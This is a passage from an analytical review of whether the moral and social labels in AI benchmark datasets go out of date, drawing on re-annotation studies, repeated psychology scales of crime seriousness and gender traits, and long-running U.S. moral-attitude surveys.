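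The 2023 results are even harder to explain by ageing. Judgments from both experienced pools were closer to the original ones (0.73 and 0.85) than to those of the 2022 control pool (0.19 and 0.42). If time were the main influence, they should have been closer to the 2022 judgments. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the annotators' background matters more than the date.

That conclusion is plausible, but it is based on very little data. Treating the 50 comments as a random sample gives each of those four values a standard error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The gap between 0.73 and 0.19 is then about 1.5 times its standard error, and the gap between 0.85 and 0.42 is slightly more than one standard error. The real uncertainty may be larger. Thirty of the 50 comments came from the 2017 dataset and 20 from the 2022 one. If the 30 came from the full collection of about 2 million comments, hardly any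 of them have ratings from 2022, and the comparisons with the control pool depend on about 20 comments.

The normalization is also questionable. The published ratios are consistent with normalizing by the earlier rounds' internal agreement on all 25,500 comments, but the xRR values come from the small sample, which Dutta and colleagues selected to cover different levels of disagreement. The raw xRR values still differ in the same direction as the ratios, at 0.139 against 0.047 for one experienced pool and 0.197 against 0.128 for the other.

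The task had changed too. The experienced annotators used the same definition of toxicity as the 2022 pools, but they also had to give a written reason for each judgment and say whether the comment would make them leave the discussion. Having to give reasons may change how people judge. The 2023 data therefore don't rule out an effect of time on toxicity ratings, but they do show that lower agreement between 2017 and 2022 is not enough to establish one.

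### When only the instructions change

Changing only the instructions to annotators can change labels by more than most accounts of drift would predict. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100 texts from each of three datasets of offensive language: HateXplain, the Social Bias Inference Corpus and the Jigsaw set, which uses the comments and ratings from Civil Comments. They labelled every text under several rules. Under the strict rule, any text containing an offensive word was offensive. Under the relaxed rule, annotators judged by their own values and could call a text offensive even if it contained no offensive word.

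Three of the researchers relabelled texts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Their strict labels matched the original ones 54% of the time, and their relaxed labels matched 86% of the time. Both sets of labels came from the same people judging the same texts in the same exercise, so neither time nor a change of annotators can explain the 32-point difference. Much of it probably comes from jokes that imply something cruel in inoffensive words. For HateXplain, the choice between the strict and relaxed rules made little difference (77% and 80%).

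Raw agreement is highest for the Jigsaw labels (91% and 92%), but it overstates their durability because most comments in that sample are harmless. Correcting for chance turns the 92% into a kappa of about 0.46 and the 86% for the Social Bias Inference Corpus into about 0.73, which reverses the order of the two datasets.

Instructions can also differ in whose standard they ask annotators to apply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment in which annotators relabelled 200 tweets from a 2017 hate speech dataset, half of them originally labelled hateful. Some annotators worked under descriptive instructions, which invite their own beliefs, and others under prescriptive instructions, which ask them to apply a set rule. Relabelling a dataset with a detailed rulebook in place of a vague question changes what the labels measure as well as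 when they were collected.

### Faults that were there from the start

For *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), academic philosophers relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the ETHICS benchmark's three sections based on moral theories: deontology (duties), virtue ethics and utilitarianism. In the utilitarianism section, where labels record which of two scenarios is more pleasant, the philosophers disagreed with the crowdworkers' label for 19% of the pairs. They also reported that a considerable share of the prompts or labels across the three sections were poor, and some of the errors raise doubts about whether the prompts measure what they are meant to.

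With 100 pairs, the 19% disagreement rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Guessing would match half of the labels, so the corresponding kappa is about 0.62.

The four years since the original labelling are unlikely to explain the poor prompts. Their text is fixed, so a prompt that fails to measure what it should has usually failed from the start. The disagreements about pleasantness could in theory include some change in taste, but it is hard to think of anything between 2020 and 2024 that would reverse people's preferences on a fifth of ordinary scenarios. A mismatch between the two groups of annotators is much more likely. The philosophers present their labels as more expert than the crowd's, which makes the exercise an audit of quality. If the benchmark is meant to record what ordinary people find pleasant, a philosopher's disagreement doesn't prove the label wrong.

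Stereotype benchmarks give clearer evidence, because researchers checked two of them almost as soon as they appeared. These benchmarks test whether a language model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a similar one without the stereotype. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), the paper that introduced one of the two, reports that five annotators assessed each of 100 examples from its own data and 100 from the other benchmark, StereoSet. By majority vote, they accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of the StereoSet examples as valid.

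Both benchmarks were still new at that point. If the first check had come in 2026, someone could easily have blamed six years of social change for the 38% of StereoSet examples that failed. Some of those examples failed by chance, since the majority averaged fewer than four of the five annotators and another panel would have decided some cases differently. The researchers who ran the check had also built the competing benchmark, although they used nearly the same instructions for both.

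*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the latest re-annotation of ETHICS, also began by removing weak items, since it considered many of them too shallow for comparing the moral reasons that people and language models give. Three people from a pool of five judged each remaining item. The paper found that a model can agree closely with people about the verdict and still give different reasons for it. The new judgments cover only a hand-picked subset and come from very few people, so they cannot be used to estimate how many labels from 2020 would now change.

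### Social Chemistry 101 after two to three years

The most direct re-annotation of everyday norms found no clear sign that the original labels had aged. For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) posted 300 items from Social Chemistry 101 on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. Between 2022 and May 2023, 612 people gave 11,294 ratings of how acceptable the actions were. The researchers kept the instructions close to the original ones and chose items with signs of controversy, which are the most likely to show a change.

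The new ratings were averaged within each demographic group, and the averages were correlated with the old labels. For people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, the correlation was 0.76. The intervening years may not be the reason it is well below 1.

A perfect match was never possible, however, because most labels in Social Chemistry 101 come from a single worker. One person's rating correlates with the average of a large group at roughly the square root of the group's internal agreement. Alpha among these volunteers was 0.51, so if the original workers were about as typical as the volunteers, the correlation should have been around 0.7 even with no gap in time. The observed correlation was 0.76, so there is no shortfall to attribute to drift.

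The correlation of 0.76 is less reassuring than it seems, because a correlation depends only on the order and spacing of the items. If everyone had become one step stricter about every action, the correlation would be the same, although a large share of the labels would be wrong. Two or three years is also a short period over which to test for change. And the annotators had changed from paid American crowdworkers to unpaid volunteers from many countries, so an opposite difference between the two groups could in principle have hidden a real change in norms.

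Santy and colleagues had 484 volunteers relabel 300 items from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset published in 2021. The correlation with the original labels was 0.70 for people from English-speaking countries. It fell to 0.45 for people who had lived longest in Latin America, partly because that group supplied less than one rating per item on average.

### No re-annotation separates time from annotators

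Researchers can attribute a changed label to time only if they hold the annotators and instructions constant, or at least measure the effect of each. None of the re-annotations of moral and social datasets described here meets this condition. The sexism and misogyny study came closest to holding the annotators constant, but it matched them only by region. There appears to be no comparable re-annotation of three other widely used sources of moral judgments: Moral Stories (short narratives about keeping and breaking norms), Scruples (the collection of Reddit dilemmas), and the training data of Delphi, a model built to give moral verdicts. Santy and colleagues did compare their volunteers' answers with Delphi's outputs, but that comparison tests the model rather than whether its training data has become outdated.

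Repeated labelling is also rare outside ethics. Inel and colleagues searched the literature on crowdsourcing and found only a handful of tasks that anyone had repeated. They analysed nine, none of which requires a moral judgment.

One of the nine does span about 20 years. Around 2001, researchers had people rate the similarity of 353 word pairs from 0 to 10, and in 2019 another team repeated the task twice on Mechanical Turk. Comparing the two new rounds shows how much the ratings vary when the date and platform stay the same. Their rank correlation with each other was 0.95, while their correlations with the old round were 0.87 and 0.84. Normalizing the published xRR values gives 0.99 between the two new rounds and 0.81 to 0.84 between the old round and the new ones.

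The baseline for judging change has to come from the same task. In a different task, workers picked the concepts relevant to a news video, and rounds at least three months apart on the same platform correlated at 0.85 to 0.91. Against that baseline, the word ratings would seem to have hardly changed in two decades.

Even for the word ratings, the platform and the annotators changed as well as the date, so the individual pairs are more informative than the totals. "Arafat" and "peace" had a high similarity score in the first round and a very low one in both 2019 rounds, as did "Maradona" and "football". New annotators might rate everything a little higher or lower, but they would be unlikely to single out pairs whose connection depends on people who were famous in the 1980s and 1990s. Most pairs kept roughly their old rank, but the labels for a few had become badly out of date.

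## Crime, gender and moral-reasoning scales checked again after decades

Psychologists have the longest records of repeated judgments of the same items. Three of their instruments measure judgments similar to those in AI benchmarks: which crimes are worse, which traits suit a man or a woman, and which reasons matter in a moral dilemma. Some later researchers kept the wording, instructions and type of participant nearly constant, so their results come closer to isolating the effect of time than re-annotations of AI datasets do.

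### Nineteen crimes compared in pairs

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described an experiment in which 266 students at the University of Chicago compared 19 offences, including homicide, forgery, adultery and vagrancy. For each of the 171 possible pairs, students underlined the offence they considered more serious, guessing if the two seemed equal. Some students in early trials hadn't known the legal terms, so Thurstone supplied a sheet of definitions.

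The method turns votes into distances. If 90% of students consider A worse than B, but only 55% consider B worse than C, then A and B lie further apart than B and C. Thurstone assumed that the same offence seems more serious on some occasions than on others, and that this variation follows a normal curve. If a share $p$ of students consider offence $k$ worse than offence $a$, the distance between them is

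$$k-a=x\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\sigma_a^2}$$

where $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_a$ measure how much judgments of each offence vary, and $x$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area below it. Each offence's final value combines its comparisons with the other 18. Seduction, which usually meant obtaining sex through a false promise of marriage, had a value of 2.273, and forgery had 1.562. With spreads of 0.438 and 0.613, the formula predicts that 83% of students would consider seduction worse than forgery. In fact, 82% did.

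All four sex offences on Thurstone's list (rape, seduction, abortion and adultery) ranked as more serious than every property offence. Coombs (1967), in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*, repeated the comparison in 1966, and researchers repeated it in 1974 with seven extra offences from the Watergate scandal. Sex offences had fallen in the ranking by 1966 and fell further by 1974. The students in the 1974 study ranked the Watergate offences below crimes that directly threaten a person, but above everything else.

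Around 1998, Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the original crime pairs and definitions to 260 college students. Bootlegging's position on the scale had changed the most. The students considered it less serious than Thurstone's students had during Prohibition, when selling alcohol was a crime across the United States. They also judged seduction more leniently. Vagrancy ranked as the least serious crime in 1927, 1966 and 1998.

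Rape ranked as the most serious crime in 1927 and homicide in 1966 and 1998, but opinion may not have changed. When Thurstone's students compared the two directly, 56% called homicide more serious. Rape ranked first only because of how the two offences compared with the other 17, and Thurstone acknowledged that unreliable data might explain the discrepancy. The majority label on a benchmark item comparing just these two crimes would probably have stayed the same for 71 years.

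Stone calls the similarity between the 1927 and 1998 scales remarkable. The correlation between them was 0.51, however, so the old values account for only about a quarter of the variance in the new ones. The correlation can also be expressed in labels. If both sets of values are roughly normally distributed, the share of pairs that changed order is

$$\frac12-\frac{\arcsin 0.51}{\pi}\approx 0.33$$

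A benchmark based on the 1927 scale would therefore contradict the 1998 scale on about 56 of the 171 pairs, compared with about 86 for a random ordering.

Stone also notes that nearly all the offences lie within the 95% control lines on a plot of one scale against the other. Researchers usually derive such lines from the scatter of the points themselves, in which case about 95% of the points will fall inside them even if the correlation is weak. Stone's lines seem to be of this kind, because vagrancy lies just outside the narrower 68% lines even though it was last on both scales. This is presumably because, when the correlation is weak, the lowest offence is expected to move towards the middle.

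Sampling error among the students is too small to explain a correlation of 0.51. With 266 people, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about three points, and each offence's value is based on 18 comparisons. The short list of offences adds more uncertainty. If the 19 are a sample of the offences Thurstone might have chosen, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.78. The two groups of students also differed in social background, because far fewer Americans went to university in 1927. The scale records only differences between offences, so it can't show whether students became more lenient about crime as a whole.

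*Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988) reported a more reassuring result. Its scales, obtained from 80 students and ten offences, were "quite similar" to those of Thurstone and Coombs. But the study left out at least nine of the original offences, possibly including those whose perceived seriousness had changed most. Borg also found that 69% of the averaged data combined distinct subgroups, which sorted the offences into sets whose seriousness they did not consider comparable. A scale like this describes a population but perhaps no individual in it, and it could stay the same even if some subgroups became stricter and others more lenient.

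### A few offences account for much of the change

A later study, Gottfredson's *Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness* (1981), shows how much a few items can lower a correlation. In it, 1,024 students at five American institutions rated 162 offences from 1 to 15. Some offences came from three earlier scales, by Sellin and Wolfgang (1964), Rossi and colleagues (1974) and Figlio (1979), so Gottfredson could compare the scores.

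| Earlier scale | Approximate gap | Correlation, all shared offences | Correlation without outliers | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellin and Wolfgang | 16 years | 0.57 | 0.83 | Use, possession and sale of marijuana; truancy |
| Rossi and colleagues | 7 years | 0.84 | 0.90 | Use and sale of marijuana; sale of heroin |
| Figlio | 2 years | 0.83 | 0.87 | A juvenile beyond control; paying for a crime; selling contaminated products |

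Across all the shared offences, the oldest scale had by far the lowest correlation with the new one. Without the outliers, its correlation was almost as high as that of the most recent earlier scale. The people who judged offences for Sellin and Wolfgang considered marijuana crimes quite serious, but the later students did not. Gottfredson attributes this to a change in attitudes, and the difference for truancy to different wording in the two studies.

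Removing the worst-fitting points always raises a correlation, so the figures without outliers overstate the agreement in all three comparisons. Still, the two studies had 29 offences in common, and three outliers that all involve the same drug are unlikely to be a coincidence. The correlations of 0.83 and 0.84 give a rough idea of how well two crime scales agree when they are only a few years apart but use different participants and methods. By comparison, 0.51 over 71 years looks like real change, although a correlation also depends on how widely the offences on a list differ in seriousness.

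Gottfredson made no comparison with Thurstone, but the full ranking of 162 offences helps to explain how views of sex offences changed. In Thurstone's 1927 ranking, adultery was above every property crime. In Gottfredson's it came 154th, well below picking a pocket (92nd) and one place above refusing to pay parking fines. Forcing a woman to have sex came 11th, just behind the killings, shootings and bombings that filled most of the top places. The two studies used different methods, but the differences are hardly enough to explain adultery's fall. Students had stopped treating adultery as a grave crime but still ranked rape among the worst, so it would be misleading to say that sex offences in general came to seem less serious.

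Students' ratings varied most for a person with no home or visible means of support (a standard deviation of 2.43 on the final scale) and for a consensual homosexual act (2.33), compared with 0.84 for armed robbery of a person. Homosexual acts ranked last of all 162 on average, but students disagreed so much that the average is a poor guide to any one student's view. National surveys show that opinion on homosexuality later changed a great deal.

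When researchers repeated Rossi's survey of 140 offences about a decade later, the perceived seriousness of white-collar crime had risen more than that of any other category, though people still considered it less serious than most other crimes.

Short descriptions make these changes harder to interpret. In *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, Trynes (1993) had 78 New Zealand students and soldiers compare ten crimes by name alone. In a second experiment, 51 people judged a mild and a severe version of each crime, which differed in the harm to the victim. The amount of harm systematically changed a crime's place on the scale. If people in 1927 and 1998 imagined different amounts of harm when they read "assault and battery", its place on the scale could change even if they would have judged any particular assault the same way. Trynes doubts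 that people picture a specific case when they read a crime's name, because participants agreed with each other about as much when they had only the names as when they had details.

Trynes also discusses "cultural lag", a term for laws that preserve an older view of how serious a crime is. In an American study from 1969, the public's preferred punishments for crimes against the person mostly matched those of the courts. In another from 1982, people found the legal punishments for such crimes too light. Opinion may have become harsher while the law stayed the same, but the two studies measured seriousness differently, and Trynes warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. A benchmark that took its labels from statutes could already be out of date when published.

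### Traits that suit a man or a woman

The Bem Sex-Role Inventory is a personality test in which people rate how well 60 adjectives describe them. Its scoring key counts 20 of the adjectives as masculine, 20 as feminine and 20 as neutral, based on how desirable other people considered each trait for a man or a woman. Bem (1974), in *The Measurement of Psychological Androgyny*, selected the adjectives from about 400 traits that 100 Stanford undergraduates rated from 1 ("Not at all desirable") to 7 ("Extremely desirable"). A typical question was "In American society, how desirable is it for a man to be truthful?" Each student rated the traits either for a man or for a woman.

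Bem collected the ratings in 1972, from 40 students in the winter and 60 in the summer. A trait qualified as masculine if the winter men, winter women, summer men and summer women each rated it significantly more desirable for a man. It qualified as feminine if all four groups rated it significantly more desirable for a woman. The masculine list includes "ambitious", "analytical" and "acts as a leader", and the feminine list includes "gentle", "gullible" and "yielding". On average, students rated the masculine traits 2.4 to 2.7 points more desirable for a man, and the feminine traits 1.8 to 2.0 points more desirable for a woman.

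Two early checks of the Bem Sex-Role Inventory disagreed. In 1977, researchers who used different instructions from Bem's found that most of the adjectives failed to qualify as masculine or feminine. In 1978, others used Bem's own instructions and confirmed 18 of the 20 masculine adjectives and 19 of the 20 feminine ones. American ideas about men and women are very unlikely to have changed that much by 1977 and changed back within a year. But someone who saw only the first check could have concluded that the test had become obsolete in three years.

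The instructions matter partly because Bem asked about society's standards. A student could truthfully answer that American society prefers ambitious men and yielding women while rejecting both preferences. Asking for the student's own opinion would measure something else. The two kinds of answer may also become outdated at different rates, since people can change their own views before they notice that others have too. Some AI datasets, such as Social Chemistry 101, contain both kinds.

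Later checks that closely followed Bem's method found only modest change. De Vita, in *Assessing the generalizability of the BEM Sex Role Inventory (BSRI)*, repeated Bem's selection procedure with 210 students in British Columbia more than 20 years later. Of 73 sex-typed items, 62 still qualified, and 88 others qualified for the first time. Holt and Ellis (1998), in *Assessing the Current Validity of the Bem Sex-Role Inventory*, confirmed all but two of the masculine and feminine adjectives, though they saw signs that traditional perceptions were weakening. A check published in 2000 found more change. CGO Insights (2026) describes a 2003 check in which Prentice and Carranza asked students about 100 traits, including 40 of Bem's, and found that people still expected men to be aggressive, ambitious, competitive and forceful.

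The largest apparent change came from a study that used a different question, *The American Male and Female 35 Years Later* (Guastello and Guastello, 2013). In 2009 and 2010, 1,075 students at two Midwestern universities sorted Bem's 60 adjectives into typically male, typically female and not gender-specific. The researchers classified each adjective by the most common answer. Sixteen of the 20 feminine adjectives were still female, but only nine of the 20 masculine ones were still male. The other 11, including "ambitious", "independent" and "analytical", had become neutral.

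| Check | Question or instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Different from Bem's | Most adjectives failed |
| 1978 | Bem's | 18 of 20 masculine and 19 of 20 feminine confirmed |
| De Vita, 1990s | Bem's selection procedure | 62 of 73 sex-typed items confirmed |
| Holt and Ellis, 1998 | Bem's criteria | All but two adjectives confirmed |
| Guastello and Guastello, 2009–2010 | Typically male, typically female or neither | 9 of 20 masculine and 16 of 20 feminine confirmed |

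Bem asked which traits are desirable in each sex, whereas Guastello and Guastello asked which are typical. For example, Bem's students considered being childlike more desirable in a woman than in a man, while the students of 2009–2010 most often called it typically male. Both could be true if people think men are more often childlike but mind it less in women. Similarly, people may still want men to be ambitious, as Prentice and Carranza found, without thinking ambition is typical of men.

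The new format also made it easier for a trait to count as neutral. If 45% of students call a trait typically male, 5% typically female and 50% neither, the most common answer is "neither", even though students who see a difference favour "male" by nine to one. Bem's method compares average ratings, so it would probably have detected this imbalance.

The number of adjectives confirmed as masculine or feminine depends as much on the agreement threshold as on the question. Earlier researchers had assigned a trait to one sex only if 75% of people agreed. When Guastello and Guastello applied that rule to the answers they had already collected, the number of confirmed adjectives fell from 25 to 12. Four of Bem's masculine adjectives ("aggressive", "dominant", "forceful" and "masculine") and eight of the feminine ones remained.

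Even an exact repeat of Bem's procedure would lose some adjectives by chance. If Bem divided the judges evenly, the smallest comparisons were between two groups of ten. Standard power calculations imply that a trait with a true gap of one standard deviation would pass all four tests only about 18% of the time. Some of the traits on the list must therefore have qualified by luck. A much larger repeat would instead find significant differences even for traits whose gap had shrunk. De Vita's 88 newly sex-typed items may be partly due to a sample twice the size of Bem's.

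Some of the change in the masculine list is probably real. If the new question had caused all of it, the feminine list should have changed about as much, but most of its adjectives remained valid. The masculine adjectives had also started out stronger, with larger gaps in 1972. Guastello and Guastello also cite earlier research in which young adults of both sexes increasingly described themselves with masculine traits but not feminine ones. They add that the Midwest tends to adopt cultural changes slowly, so students elsewhere might have changed more.

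The most recent check does not settle how much has changed. In *Changing Perceptions of Masculinity and Femininity in America?*, Bell (2022) asked 56 students at a university in New England the desirability question again. They rated some traits as less gendered than students had 20 years earlier, and others as more gendered. With so few people and 60 traits, chance alone would move some ratings in each direction.

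### Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

The Defining Issues Test, first published in 1974, scores people on the reasons they find important in moral dilemmas, not on what they decide. In one story, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. After each story, participants rate and rank twelve considerations by importance. Some appeal to personal interest and some to existing norms. Others are "postconventional", which roughly means judging rules by ideals that a whole society could share. The theory behind the test treats these as the most advanced, and the traditional score measures, as a percentage, how much a participant prefers them.

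The developers of the Defining Issues Test left it unchanged for over 25 years so that they could compare results across studies. By then, one of its six stories still treated the Vietnam War as a current event, and one item called Asian Americans "Orientals". *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) introduced a revised version with clearer instructions and five stories, each with a counterpart in the old test. A father who considers stealing food for his starving family replaced Heinz, and students now demonstrated against American foreign policy rather than the Vietnam War. The new wording names no particular war, so it should date more slowly.

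At the same time, the researchers introduced a new scoring method and new checks for careless or invented answers. The old score counted only which considerations a participant ranked highest. The new score also reflects how clearly the participant rejects less advanced considerations, and it uses ratings as well as rankings. The old checks had led researchers to discard more than 10% of participants in a typical sample.

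Rest and colleagues gave both versions to 200 people, from ninth-graders to graduate students. The old checks kept 154 of them and the new ones kept 192. Since the test is meant to measure development, more educated people should score higher. The correlation between score and level of education was 0.62 for the old version and 0.69 for the new one. Scores also correlated with opinions on civil liberties and other rights, at 0.40 for the old version and 0.51 for the new one, after controlling for religious fundamentalism and political conservatism.

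Rest and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to the new scoring and checks. They found the new stories useful because they were shorter and more up to date, but not much more valid. Even the old version, with its references to Vietnam, still separated the groups clearly in 1999, when ninth-graders averaged 23 and graduate and professional students averaged 54.

This is probably because the scoring key doesn't depend on how most people resolve the dilemma. The majority answer to whether students should protest against the Vietnam War could have changed between 1974 and 1999, and a key that recorded the 1974 answer would then have been wrong. The Defining Issues Test uses the war only as the setting for a conflict between protest and public order, which participants can weigh without a current opinion about Vietnam, as long as the story still makes sense.

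This suggests that a moral benchmark's answer key can stay valid longer if it is based on reasons rather than verdicts. But Rest and colleagues compared the two versions in the same year, so they did not measure how the old version's validity had changed since 1974, and nearly all the people they tested were American students. Finding out whether a model knows what a population considers wrong still requires a test of verdicts.

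A key based on reasons also depends on the theory behind it. Anyone who rejects the claim that postconventional thinking is more advanced has no reason to consider a higher score better, and new stories would not change that. Some critics also saw the scores as partly a measure of political identity. Rest and colleagues answer that scores still predict people's views on rights after controlling for conservatism and religious belief. But if the considerations that count as advanced sound like one political camp's arguments, scores could rise or fall with that camp's support, even if nobody reasons better or worse.

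## Surveys of how fast public attitudes and everyday norms change

The psychological scales give two or three readings decades apart, too few to show when a judgment changed or how quickly. Opinion surveys fill that gap because they put the same questions to a new sample of the public every year or two. The General Social Survey has done so in the United States since 1972. According to NORC's *What's New in 2024*, a guide from the organisation that runs it, the survey keeps its sampling method and the wording of old questions as constant as possible, so that differences between years reflect opinion. (Dated answers like these can also be used to test language models, as with the ChronoCulture survey pairs.)

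Each survey sample is also meant to represent the same population, whereas a crowdwork platform's workforce can change between rounds of labelling. With about 1,000 respondents, random sampling and inconsistency in people's own answers together give a percentage a margin of error of about four points.

### Why the wording has to stay the same

The American polling company Gallup has asked adults every May since 2001 whether they consider a list of behaviours morally acceptable or morally wrong. In the first poll, it also asked whether it is wrong for a man and a woman to have sex before marriage. 60% said it wasn't wrong, but only 53% called sex between an unmarried man and woman morally acceptable. The share calling it morally acceptable has since risen by about half a percentage point per year, so the difference in wording had as much effect as 15 years of social change.

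The answer options in a survey can even reverse the label a benchmark takes from it. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether various acts are morally acceptable, morally wrong or "not a moral issue". On abortion, 47% said wrong, 31% not a moral issue and 21% acceptable. Gallup records "not a moral issue" only if people volunteer it, and hardly anyone does. In its 2026 poll, 49% called abortion acceptable and 41% wrong. A benchmark that used the most common answer would label abortion "wrong" on Pew's data and "acceptable" on Gallup's.

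Earlier questions in the same interview also affect the answers. Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) shows that 42% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in May 2004, when the question followed others about gay rights. Support was 33% in March and 32% in July of that year, when the survey didn't include those other questions.

A change in question wording can create a break in a long-running survey series. Until 2010, Gallup defined polygamy as one husband having more than one wife. In 2011 it changed this to a married person having more than one spouse, and acceptance rose from 7% to 11% that year. Gallup's 25-year review, *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, dates the growing acceptance of polygamy to 2011 without mentioning the new definition. Most of the growth is probably real, since acceptance reached 23% by 2022 under the new wording,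 but the initial rise of four percentage points may be due to the change in definition.

Survey methods change too. The General Social Survey relied mainly on in-person interviews until the pandemic moved most of its 2021 round online. People may admit unpopular views more readily online than to an interviewer. NORC reports that fewer people now agree to take part, and it introduced new weights in 2024 to keep the sample representative.

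The greatest limitation is coverage. Gallup asks about 20 behaviours, while Social Chemistry 101 contains 292,000 rules of thumb. The survey questions are also much broader. "Sex between teenagers" could refer to two 19-year-olds or two 14-year-olds. The General Social Survey question that Downey quotes in *Sexual morality* specifies ages 14 to 16, but even that question gives less detail about the situation than most benchmark items do.

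### Rates of change by topic

The long-term Gallup figures below come from *Values and Beliefs* (Gallup, 2023), which lists every reading up to that year. Most of the 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. The General Social Survey shares come from Demo Memo (2022), a blog about demographic trends. The 2020 column shows opinion around the time annotators labelled ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101.

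| Topic | First share | Share in 2020 | Later share | Years between first and later | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations "not wrong at all" (General Social Survey) | 11% (1973) | – | 61% (2021) | 48 | +1.0 |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% (2001) | 66% | 62% (2026) | 25 | +0.9 |
| Divorce | 59% (2001) | 77% | 74% (2026) | 25 | +0.6 |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 45% (2002) | 66% | 58% (2026) | 24 | +0.5 |
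| Abortion | 42% (2001) | 44% | 49% (2026) | 25 | +0.3 |
| Extramarital affairs | 7% (2001) | 9% | 8% (2025) | 24 | 0.0 |
| Gambling | 63% (2003) | 71% | 57% (2026) | 23 | −0.3 |
| The death penalty | 63% (2001) | 54% | 52% (2026) | 25 | −0.4 |
| Medical testing on animals | 65% (2001) | 56% | 48% (2023) | 22 | −0.8 |
| Changing one's gender | 46% (2021) | – | 38% (2026) | 5 | −1.6 |

If each reading has a margin of error of four or five points, the difference between two readings has a margin of about six. Over 25 years, that margin is only a quarter of a point per year, so the rise for same-sex relations is far outside it and the rise for abortion is barely outside it. Over five years, the margin is more than a point per year, so the rate for changing one's gender is much less certain than it looks.

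Attitudes on most of these topics also changed at an uneven rate. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations rose by two percentage points between 1973 and 1990, then by 48 over the next 31 years. Anyone relying on the earlier rate in 1990 would have greatly overestimated how long a label would last.

Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations peaked at 71% in 2022 and fell to 64% in 2023. Four consecutive polls have put it at 62% to 64%, so a chance dip is unlikely. Support for same-sex marriage has also fallen, from 71% in 2022 and 2023 to 65%. Acceptance of gambling has fallen even more, from 71% in both 2020 and 2022 to 63% in 2025 and 57% in 2026, a reversal that its average rate does not show.

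It will take another year of data to confirm some of the most recent falls. Acceptance of having a baby outside marriage dropped from 67% to 58% between May 2025 and May 2026, as much as it had risen in the ten years after 2002. Acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to 83% after more than a decade of little change. Acceptance fell significantly for five of the 20 behaviours that year and rose significantly for none. Because these results all come from the same poll, a 2026 sample with slightly too many people with strict moral views would have lowered many of the figures together. Gallup also weighted the 2026 sample by party identification, which it did not list among its weights for 2023.

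Survey results can shift by several percentage points in a year even when long-term opinion is stable. The share of Americans who call extramarital affairs wrong rose from 87% in 2002 to 93% in 2003, yet Gallup (2003) found no lasting change since the late 1960s and early 1970s.

### Generational replacement and changes of mind

Public opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind, because young people reach adulthood and older people die. This is generational replacement. If $A$ is the share of all adults who accept some behaviour, $a_y$ the share among new adults and $a_o$ the share among those who die, the yearly change from replacement is approximately

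$$\Delta A = e\,(a_y-A)+d\,(A-a_o)$$

where $e$ and $d$ are the numbers of new adults and deaths as fractions of the adult population. The United States has about 270 million adults. Roughly 4 million people turn 18 each year and 3 million adults die, so $e$ is about 1.5% and $d$ about 1.1%.

In Gallup's 2026 poll, 81% of people aged 18 to 34 accepted gay or lesbian relations, compared with 48% of those aged 55 and over and 62% of all adults. If new adults resemble the younger group and those who die resemble the older one, generational replacement adds about 0.4 points per year to overall acceptance. Replacement is slow because few people enter or leave the adult population each year. It is also fairly predictable, since birth and death rates change gradually and pollsters can measure the age gap in advance.

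Between 2001 and 2022, acceptance rose by about 1.5 points per year. Even if the age gaps had been twice as wide, generational replacement would have accounted for less than one point of that yearly rise, so many people must have changed their minds, or at least the answers they gave. Gallup (2015) found that older Americans' attitudes were changing just as fast as younger people's, and a later Gallup analysis found proportionately larger changes among older people. Comparing age groups is an imperfect test, because someone aged 45 in 2001 had joined the oldest group by 2015. Tracking birth cohorts across surveys better separates replacement from changes in individuals' answers.

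People can change their minds quickly, and in either direction. Acceptance of changing one's gender fell by eight points between 2021 and 2026, although generational replacement alone should have raised it by about two, given that the age gaps are the same size as those for same-sex relations.

As younger generations replace older ones, acceptance of medical testing on animals seems likely to fall. Gallup's *Adultery, Cloning Still Seen as Most Immoral Behaviors* (2025) reports that most Americans aged 55 and over find such tests acceptable, while fewer young adults do. This forecast depends on each new generation resembling the last, though. According to the 25-year review, Americans under 35 have recently become less accepting of pornography, sex between teenagers and extramarital affairs.

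### Everyday norms over two decades

Most benchmark items about norms are more mundane than Gallup's topics. The closest survey equivalent is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. The study surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. Each participant rated some of the 150 combinations of 15 behaviours and ten situations, such as kissing in a job interview or laughing in a library, on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". Like Social Chemistry 101, the study pairs short descriptions of acts with social judgments, but it uses each society's average rating instead of a single person's label.

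Twelve of the behaviours and all ten situations came from a survey that Gelfand and colleagues conducted between 2000 and 2003. The main comparison covers 22 of the countries in both studies. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the ratings over the ten situations.

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Countries where it became more acceptable (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |
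| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 9 |
| Singing | 0.00 | 9 |
| Talking | −0.02 | 10 |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 8 |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 9 |
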